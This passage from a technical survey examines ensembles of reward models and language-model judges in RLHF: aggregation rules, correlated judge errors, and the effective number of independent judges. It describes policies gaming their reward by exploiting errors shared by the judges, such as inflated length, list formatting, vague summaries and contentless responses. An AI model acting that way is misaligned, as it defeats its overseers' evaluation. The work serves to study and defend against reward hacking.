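Let $r_1,\dots,r_k$ be the scores that $k$ members give one response, and $\bar r$ their mean. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of merging them:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad R_{\min}=\min_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{weighted}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The second rule is called worst-case optimisation. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, subtracts the variance of the members' scores as a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty.

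Suppose three members score three responses. Response A gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and response B gets 1.6, 0.9 and 0.2. Response C is wrong, but all three members give it 1.5 because it contains something they overrate.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Weighted, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.50 |

Between A and B, the mean prefers B and the other two rules prefer A. The better choice depends on why the members disagree about B. If the first member has overrated B, A is the better choice. But the third member may have underrated B because it is an unusual correct answer, in which case the other two rules discard the better response. The minimum in effect gives every member a veto. It is also noisier than the mean. If five members make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the standard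 deviation of their mean is 0.45 and that of their minimum is 0.67.

No rule helps with C because the members agree on its score, so the variance is zero and the minimum equals the mean. The cautious rules widen C's lead over the better of the other two responses, from 0.6 under the mean to 0.7 under the weighted rule and 0.8 under the minimum. A penalty on disagreement favours whatever the members agree on, including a mistake. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues, estimating the risk from errors that all members share requires information from outside the ensemble.

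The effect of $\lambda$ in the weighted rule depends on the scale of the rewards. In the example, the rule switches from B to A when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.31, or about 0.21 if the developer computes the variance with $k-1$ in the denominator. Because variance is in squared units, multiplying every score by ten makes the penalty ten times as large relative to the mean for the same $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.5$, A would then score 7.7 and B would score -7.3. A $\lambda$ from one experiment therefore can't be reused for a reward on another scale. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the standard deviation instead.

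The median is another option. *RoPoLL* (2026) recommends a generalised version, the geometric median, for panels of language-model judges, because a minority of judges with arbitrarily bad scores can't move it far. Those panels evaluate models rather than supply a training reward. In the example, B has the higher median, 0.9 to 0.8. The median protects against an extreme score from one member, but it doesn't penalise disagreement.

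Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the three main rules from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift weight towards the members with the lowest scores but pays a price of $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The worst average that the adversary can produce is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

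The result approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows very large and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. For values in between, the first two terms of an expansion give the weighted rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$, which is exact if the uncertainty about the reward is normally distributed.

For response B at $\beta=1$, the full formula and the weighted rule both give 0.74. At $\beta=0.1$, the full formula gives 0.31, while the weighted rule gives -0.73, lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues note that no reweighting of the members could justify such a score. A developer can tell that $\lambda$ is too large if the weighted rule often returns a score below the lowest member score.

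For simplicity, the researchers set this $\beta$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty, which would save the developer from tuning $\lambda$. But a common KL weight of 0.01 would then imply $\lambda=50$, while the values that have worked in experiments are 0.5 or less. The work is theoretical, so this default still needs testing. They also point out that a small ensemble estimates its own uncertainty poorly. With five members, and again assuming normality, the relative error of the estimated variance is about 71%.

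### Early results with learned reward models

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in 2023, using the gold-scorer design. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold scorer had 7 billion, and their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different seeds.

In best-of-K sampling with K up to 12,500, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model. The improvement reached about 75% when 25% of the training labels were flipped. Combining scores with the minimum or the weighted rule led to no overoptimisation in either case, but taking the mean did lead to it when labels were flipped.

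PPO was harder to control. The minimum and the weighted rule reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

The members' disagreement during training helps explain the difference between the rules. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean, but only about 20% under the weighted rule with $\lambda=0.1$. The policy that maximised the mean was apparently finding responses that only some members overrated.

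The gains held across different reward model sizes and amounts of data, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. Adding a fourth member to an ensemble of three improved results noticeably, but a fifth usually added little. Other researchers adopted the rules as standard baselines. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for instance, ran all three with five reward models and chose $\lambda$ from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01.

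The design suited ensembles, however, because the researchers flipped labels at random, and models with different seeds can absorb random errors differently. Human raters also make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, and five models trained on the same ratings will all tend to learn them.

Eisenstein and colleagues worked with human preference labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also tested whether varying the seed during fine-tuning is enough. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. A *pretrain ensemble* combined five models from different copies, and a *finetune ensemble* combined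 five from the same copy.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But for both dialogue and summaries, two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Models with the same pretraining agreed more throughout, and they tended to share the errors that a policy exploits.

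Pretrain ensembles accordingly did better. When the largest reward models chose among sampled summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's output in 90% of cases with a pretrain ensemble, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 85.3% with a single model. For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a separate policy at each of several KL weights and scored the results with a larger reward model. With weaker KL penalties, the policies moved further from their starting point, and the larger model's score sometimes fell even as the training objective improved. This was most pronounced with single models, happened in many cases with finetune ensembles, and happened with pretrain ensembles only when the smallest reward models supplied the reward. A prompted PaLM 2 judge, which had not seen the preference data, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model.

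The choice of reward models mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. Differences between rules were small, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. Cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on summaries. This doesn't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, whose mean rule failed when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Cautious rules seem to help when the reward models are noisy, and to help less when the models are fairly accurate or make the same errors.

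Some exploits survived even the pretrain ensembles:

- On dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data, for both preferred and rejected responses.
- On Reddit summaries, the average length doubled, and so did the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its source.
- In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

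The researchers tracked these exploits for the mean rule and for the individual members. Only three of the five members raised the share of lists to about 50% when used alone, so a stricter rule, such as taking the minimum score, might have slowed that exploit. The factuality exploit appeared with every member, so taking the minimum could not correct it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well close to their training data but underestimate it far away. The policy can therefore move into a region where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

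### Cheaper ensembles and what they give up

A full ensemble multiplies the memory and compute needed for scoring. Five reward models of 7 billion parameters take up about 70 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with 14 for one, and every response needs five passes. Pretraining each model separately takes far more compute, unless suitable models already exist. Researchers have tried three ways to reduce these requirements, but all of them start from a single pretrained model, so they lose the diversity from separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

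Of the ways to build a reward model ensemble, putting several scoring heads on one model takes the least compute and memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three linear heads to one reward model and used the minimum of their scores as the reward. Each head adds only a few thousand parameters, and one pass through the model serves all of them. In PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and reward models of the same size, the three heads reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models and needed one epoch of reward training instead of three.

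The heads can differ only in how they weigh the same internal features, so if those features miss an error, no head can detect it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* recounts an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which the uncertainty estimated by an ensemble of similar reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the summarisation task explains that result, since their own prompts were mostly general instructions. They used three ensemble members because earlier work had found no gain from more, although Coste and colleagues did report a gain from a fourth.

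Low-rank adapters let ensemble members differ somewhat more. An adapter leaves the model's weight matrices frozen and learns a small correction to each one, stored as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The developer stores one shared base model and a small set of corrections for each member. Because the corrections change the computation at every layer, each member still needs its own pass through the model, so adapters save memory but little scoring time. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of earlier methods, reports that adapter ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than linear heads.

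Weight averaging removes the extra cost of scoring altogether. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned $M$ reward models from one pretrained model, varying the learning rate, the dropout rate, the data order and the starting checkpoint. They then averaged the parameters $\phi_i$ instead of the scores:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Averaging the parameters of several reward models produces a single reward model. This works when the members are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, because their parameters stay close enough together. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. In tests, the averaged model was at least as accurate as its members were on average.

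Weight averaging reduces the influence of rarely learned features more than score averaging does. In a simplified model of an ensemble with many members, a feature that each training run learns with probability $p$ has influence proportional to $p$ when scores are averaged and $p^2$ when parameters are averaged. A feature that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its influence under score averaging and 4% under weight averaging. This can explain why weight averaging memorised fewer corrupted examples than score averaging after the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels. But a feature that every run learns ($p=1$) keeps its full influence under both methods. Ramé and colleagues warn that if each member relies on the length of a summary, the averaged model will probably do so too.

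Their reward models learned from preferences supplied by PaLM-L, a language-model judge, so the experiment is a form of AI feedback. A policy trained with the averaged weights of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. PaLM-L also judged these comparisons, so they can't reveal errors in its preferences. Averaging ten models delayed the decline in quality but did not raise the peak. To save resources, the researchers compared weight averaging only with an ensemble that combined the scores of two reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would beat an ensemble of five or six.

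Averaging parameters also discards the members' disagreement, so a developer can't combine averaging with the weighted rule or use disagreement to flag doubtful responses. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows the method failing when the members share an error. It retested weight averaging with reward models that scored biased responses above unbiased ones. The rate of biased responses rose under both PPO and best-of-K, and under PPO it rose faster than with two other reward models designed to resist hacking.

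### Language-model judges as members

Adding prompted judges increases only the compute needed for scoring. A training step with 128 prompts and eight responses each needs 1,024 verdicts with one judge and 5,120 with five. Over 500 steps, five judges produce about 2.6 million verdicts. The developer should therefore know whether the extra judges improve the policy.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this with GRPO in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (not Soumik's work of the same main title). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science questions, and each judge rated responses against a written rubric for the question. The table shows the scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, for one pair of judges.

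| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Mean of the two | 0.307 |
| Mean, with disputed responses masked | 0.347 |

Taking the plain mean of the judges' scores gave a worse reward than using the better judge alone. A developer who could tell which judge was better would have done well to use only that one.

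Masking improved the result from 0.307 to 0.347. When the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers replaced the response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group. This made the response's advantage zero, so the policy learned nothing from it. The weighted rule would have lowered the reward and pushed the policy away from the response. Masking is the milder choice when the disputed response may well be correct. The improvement is surprisingly large given that masking affected only about 5% of responses. The researchers tried several thresholds and reported the best, which may account for part of the gain.

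They also weighted each judge by its confidence. Some judges expose the probabilities that they assign to each rating from 1 to 5, and from these one can compute an expected rating $E_j$ and a variance $V_j$ for judge $j$. The reward is proportional to

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

If one judge is certain of a 4 and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, the weights are 1 and 0.2. The combined rating is then 3.8, compared with 3.5 for a plain average of the expected ratings. This weighting can still favour a wrong rating, because a judge can be confident and wrong. Used alone, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as the judges, it scored 0.330, below DeepSeek-V3.1 by itself.

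Combining confidence weighting with masking gave the best result, 0.364. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so this policy had trained on the preferences of the model that graded it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with an answer key, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a small gain for twice the judging cost.

*EvoLM* (2026) found even less benefit from extra judges. It combined five small models, of 1 to 4 billion parameters, in five ways, and adding judges did not improve the training signal. Plain averaging failed most visibly, which the paper attributes to the judges' differing calibration scrambling the ranking of responses. Among the multi-judge variants, a reward that penalised disagreement produced the best policy. Both experiments therefore count against the plain mean, which did well with Eisenstein and colleagues'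 reward models. Those reward models came from one recipe and were about equally accurate, while the judges in these two experiments differed in quality and in how they used the scoring scale.

Neither masking nor confidence weighting corrects a preference that the judges share. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on either judge in the table made responses longer. On a subset of HealthBench, the average length rose from 1,610 characters before training to 3,016 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 4,260 with DeepSeek-V3.1. An explicit length penalty was more effective than adding a second judge could be. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the penalty cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

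## How many independent opinions a panel of judges holds

Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, so a panel can provide much less information than its size suggests. The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance as the panel's average. Measured values are usually between one and four, even for panels of ten or twenty.

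### From correlation to an effective number

Consider a panel of $J$ judges (this $J$ has nothing to do with the signal factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$) that score on a common scale. Let $e_j$ be the error of judge $j$ on a response, and suppose every judge's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs. The variance of the summed errors consists of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, and the covariances average $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the mean error:

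$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

The mean error of $n$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Four judges with $\rho=0.6$ count as $4/2.8$, or about 1.4, independent judges. Their average has 70% of the error variance of a single judge, whereas the average of four independent judges would have 25%. Doubling the panel to eight raises the effective number only to 1.5. As $J$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, which is 1.7 here, so adding judges with the same correlation can never make the panel as accurate as two independent judges.

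The formula assumes that all judges have the same error variance. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that when the variances differ, the formula describes an average of standardised errors, not of the raw scores that a developer would average. For judges with unequal variances, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* multiplies $J$ by the sum of the error variances and divides by the sum of all entries in the error covariance matrix. This gives the same result as the simple formula when the variances are equal.

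### What researchers have measured

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs came from a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each one, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli recorded which judges were wrong on each of 1,000 pairs, then measured how correlated the errors were between judges.

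The average correlation between judges was 0.391, and $9/(1+8\times0.391)$ is 2.18. This matches Kohli's figure, but Kohli used the same formula, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. A second estimate, based on the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, doesn't assume that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, and it gave 2.16.

The panel's accuracy is a more independent test. Kohli simulated judges that kept their individual error patterns at each level of difficulty but voted independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, while the real majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other inference datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, though finding that judge requires labelled data.

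People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings. When several judges reject a questionable label, they are all marked wrong at once, which raises the measured correlation. Kohli therefore repeated the calculation on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and the effective number rose only to 2.67.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applied the same formula to ten open-weight judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product descriptions for online shops. The last row of the table comes from an audit of four learned reward models.

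| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs with step-by-step reasoning | 9 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* | 4 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 1.5 to 1.6 |

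The correlations in the fourth and last rows follow from the effective numbers. The reward models' correlation may be too high, because the audit measured their errors against another reward model.

A panel with a low effective number can still outperform each of its judges. The 21 combinations in *SynthAVE* did so together, although they counted as fewer than three independent judges. Kohli's panel did not, and six of its nine judges each lowered its accuracy. The first few judges also provide most of the benefit. In Kohli's data, three judges counted as 1.69 independent judges on average, five as 1.96 and all nine as 2.18.

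The number of independent opinions on a panel should be estimated from correlations between the judges' errors rather than their scores, since the scores of two flawless judges would correlate perfectly. *RoPoLL* reports average correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 between judges on preference data and derives limits of about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges. These appear to be correlations between scores, so some of the agreement may come from judges being right, and the true limits could be higher.

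### Why different companies' models make the same mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies, as developers often do, makes their errors differ less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 for the two pairs of judges from the same company and at an average of 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and themost similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Family made a larger difference in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a new family added more than a new prompt did.

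Models also share mistakes when they answer questions instead of judging answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

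Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The researchers therefore compared the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

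$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Both quantities use the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so two models agree on an error only if they favour the same wrong answer. Among 130 models, $\kappa$ rose with accuracy, although the comparison included only models from different developers. Both studies covered models that are now old, but the strong correlations in Kohli's more recent panel suggest that the problem persists.

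Voting can't recover knowledge that only a minority of models has. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

The similarity between the policy and its judge also matters, because a judge that would make the same mistake as the policy is unlikely to reject it. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers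 controlled for accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, but it is a reason to avoid a panel made up entirely of models from the policy's own family.

### Shared error and disagreement

An average correlation describes a panel as a whole. To see what a policy can exploit, it helps to divide each judge's error into two parts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* writes the score that judge $j$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

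$$r_j(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_j(x)+e_j(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the target quality, $b_j$ is an offset that applies to all responses to the prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies between responses. The offset can't change which response wins, so only $e_j$ matters for selection. In the simplest version, $e_j=c+u_j$. The *shared error* $c$ is the same for every judge, and the individual errors $u_j$ are independent of one another and of $c$. Averaging leaves the shared error untouched and divides the variance of the individual errors by $J$:

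$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. The shared error cancels when one subtracts that mean, and if the judges have the same prompt offsets, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)=\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

The variance of the mean error and the expected disagreement add up to $\sigma^2$. For a given error variance per judge, a panel that disagrees more therefore has a more accurate average. Four judges with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.6$ have an expected disagreement of 0.30, and the variance of their mean error is 0.70. With $\rho=0.1$, the disagreement is 0.675 and the variance is 0.325.

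Unanimity is therefore weak evidence of correctness. Kohli's nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The average correlation between judges' errors can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.46. All 15 were wrong together on 3.3% of the questions, but a standard statistical model would need a correlation of about 0.88 to produce that rate. That estimate rests on only 16 questions. Failures shared by the whole panel matter most in training, because no aggregation rule can correct them.

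Disagreement between judges may still show where a label would be most informative, though the evidence for this is weak. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compared policies trained on preference pairs from high-disagreement prompts with policies trained on pairs from randomly chosen prompts. A separate judge scored the high-disagreement policies 0.023 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from -0.023 to 0.069. With only three training runs per method, the experiment neither establishes a benefit nor rules one out.

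### How search magnifies the remaining error

The variance of the mean error describes a response chosen without regard to its score, whereas best-of-K tends to select overrated responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves a limit on the expected *overstatement*, the amount by which the panel's score exceeds the selected response's quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}]\le\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

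The limit leaves out the prompt's offset, which is the same for every response. It applies if large errors in the panel's mean are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $v$. The proof begins with the fact that the selected response's error can't exceed the largest error among the K responses. Let $z_1,\dots,z_K$ be the panel's mean errors on them. For any positive $\lambda$,

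$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k z_k\right]\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda z_k}\right]\le\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The first inequality holds because the sum of exponentials is at least its largest term, and the second uses the assumption about large errors. Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$ minimises the right-hand side and gives the limit. The K errors need not be independent.

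For the four judges with $\rho=0.6$ and $\sigma^2=1$, $v$ is 0.7, and the limit is about 1.97 for K = 16 and 2.79 for K = 256. With a single judge ($v=1$), the limit is 2.35 for K = 16. Four judges reach that limit at about 52 samples, so drawing three or four times as many responses cancels the protection that the three extra judges provide. Adding more judges of the same kind can't prevent this, because even an infinitely large panel with $\rho=0.6$ has a limit of 2.58 for K = 256, which is above the single judge's 2.35 for K = 16.

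The expected loss in quality, measured as the gap between the best response and the selected one, is at most twice the limit on overstatement, because the selected response may be overrated and the best one underrated.

These are upper limits, and actual errors can be much smaller. In one test with two reward models and an estimated $v$ of 0.70, the largest error among 16 responses averaged 0.90, less than half the limit of 1.97. The researchers measured quality with a third reward model, so the 0.90 is approximate.

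Policy training can also break the assumption behind the limit. The proof allows each response to depend on earlier scores, but the panel's errors must still average to zero given the search so far. A policy that has learned to write responses the judges overrate violates this condition. The limit therefore applies to best-of-K with a fixed policy, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* does not extend it to a full reinforcement learning run.

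### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

If the shared error does the damage, a developer would naturally want to estimate it from the judges' scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that this is impossible without further information. Take any quantity $h(x,y)$ that differs between responses and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Add it to the quality of each response and subtract it from every judge's error:

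$$q'=q+h,\qquad e'_j=e_j-h$$

The sum of quality, offset and error hasn't changed, so every score is the same as before. The differences between judges are also the same, because all their errors have moved by the same amount. But the shared error has changed by $h$, which could have been almost anything. Two very different divisions into quality and error therefore fit the same scores perfectly, and collecting more scores doesn't help to choose between them.

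Suppose a policy writes a long and a short response with equal probability, and every judge gives the long one 8 points and the short one 6. The judges may be right, or the true qualities may be 6 and 8, with every judge overrating the long response by 2 points and underrating the short one by 2. Disagreement is zero in both cases. Xu and colleagues' result about length bias has the same form, with $h$ restricted to the difference between elaborate and terse responses. Similarly, a record of training scores can look the same whether the policy is improving or exploiting its judge.

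The proof leaves two options, which are to obtain labels from outside the panel or to assume something about how shared errors behave. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes the second. It looks for hidden factors that move many judges' scores at once. To find them, it splits the inverse covariance matrix of the scores into two parts, one for direct links between a few pairs of judges and one for a small number of factors that affect the whole panel. It treats the strongest factor as quality and the rest as shared biases, then weights each judge by how closely its scores follow the quality factor.

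CARE was tested with panels of 11 to 20 small language-model judges on 12 datasets. On the six datasets with numerical ratings, its average error was 5% to 33% lower than the plain mean's. On the other six, which had binary labels or preferences, a second version designed for such data was more accurate than the plain mean every time, but the original version was less accurate on three. On one dataset of reviews, one of the factors that CARE treated as a bias had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which suggests that CARE can separate length from quality in some cases.

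CARE depends on quality being the strongest factor in the judges' scores. If the scores vary more with length than with quality, CARE will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges that follow it most closely. Training makes this more likely, because a policy that exploits a feature produces more responses in which that feature determines the scores. The method also failed to remove some known exploits. When the researchers gave the panel six contentless responses from the experiments on false acceptances, majority voting accepted them 44% to 67% of the time, depending on the response. The second version of CARE never accepted two of the six but accepted the other four 37% to 50% of the time. The researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated examples to identify the quality factor when quality may not be the strongest one, but the developer then needs outside labels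 again.

### How an imperfect label imitates a shared error

Outside labels can also be wrong, and an error in a label looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Suppose the label for a response is $\tilde q=q+\eta$, where $\eta$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$, unrelated to the judges' errors. A developer who subtracts the label from each judge's score obtains $e_j-\eta$ instead of $e_j$. Because the same $-\eta$ appears in every judge's measured error, it adds $\tau^2$ to the measured variance of the panel's mean error and leaves disagreement among the judges unchanged.

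Label noise can make a panel look much less independent than it is. Four judges with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.5$ count as 1.6 independent judges, and the variance of their mean error is 0.625. Label noise with a variance of 1 doubles each judge's measured variance to 2 and raises the measured covariance between judges from 0.5 to 1.5. The measured correlation is then 0.75, and the panel appears to count as 1.2 independent judges. A developer might therefore abandon a useful panel because of errors in the label.

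A second label with independent errors solves this. One computes the panel's mean error twice, once against each label, and takes the covariance of the two results over all responses:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(\bar e-\eta_1,\;\bar e-\eta_2\right)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$$

The noise terms drop out because $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are unrelated to each other and to $\bar e$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* checked this with 200,000 simulated responses from the four-judge example. As the noise variance rose from 0 to 1, the one-label estimate grew from 0.62 to 1.63, while the two-label estimate stayed at 0.62.

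Independent label errors are hard to obtain. Two related language models are unsuitable for the same reasons that they make a poor panel. In the paper's tests, two reward models from different families, used as labels, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and -0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders. An exact answer check combined with a judge outside the panel is more credible.

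The correction is only approximate for pass-or-fail labels. A mistaken label is always too low for a correct response and too high for a wrong one, so the errors of two labels are linked through the true answer even if the labellers err independently. The problem disappears if one of the labels is exact.

### A test with 31 panels

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also tested real panels against exact answers. The researchers formed all 31 possible panels, counting single models, from five learned reward models: three related DeBERTa models, one model based on Gemma and one based on Mistral. A small policy, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 responses to each of 320 GSM8K problems. The researchers used 200 problems to fit the aggregation rules and estimate error variances, and kept the other 120 for the final test.

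The full panel of five selected a correct response slightly more often than single reward models did on average, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It reduced overstatement more clearly, by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is expected in theory, because averaging removes individual errors that inflate the winning score, but the shared error can still put the wrong response first.

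No aggregation rule selected significantly better responses than the plain mean. With K = 32 responses per problem, the mean chose a correct response on 12 of the 120 test problems. The minimum, a penalty on disagreement and a weighting based on the measured covariances each chose one on 13. CARE chose one on 11, and the reward model that had looked best on the fitting data chose one on 9. All of these methods fell far short of the maximum of 44, the number of problems with at least one correct response among the 32.

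Kohli found a similar pattern for language-model judges. Weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error rates with an established crowdsourcing method closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority vote and the simulated vote of independent judges. Weights based on the correlations between the judges' errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on another dataset.

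The researchers also tried to turn the limit on overstatement into a *certificate*, a guarantee calculated from data for one panel. The method compares two responses to each problem, measures their errors against two labels and adds a safety margin to the estimated variance. With 80 pairs of responses, the median estimate was 0.017 and the safety margin was 0.61. The guarantees were correct, but in all 855 combinations of panel, rule and K they were no tighter than what the scoring scale already ensured. Reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

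The audit was narrow, covering one task and at most 32 responses per problem, and it used reward models instead of prompted judges. Only about 3% of the policy's responses were correct, so a difference of one problem changed the ranking of the rules. The audit selected among finished responses and did not train a policy on the panel's scores, so it cannot show how the rules would compare after several hundred updates.

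### Measuring a panel before paying for more judges

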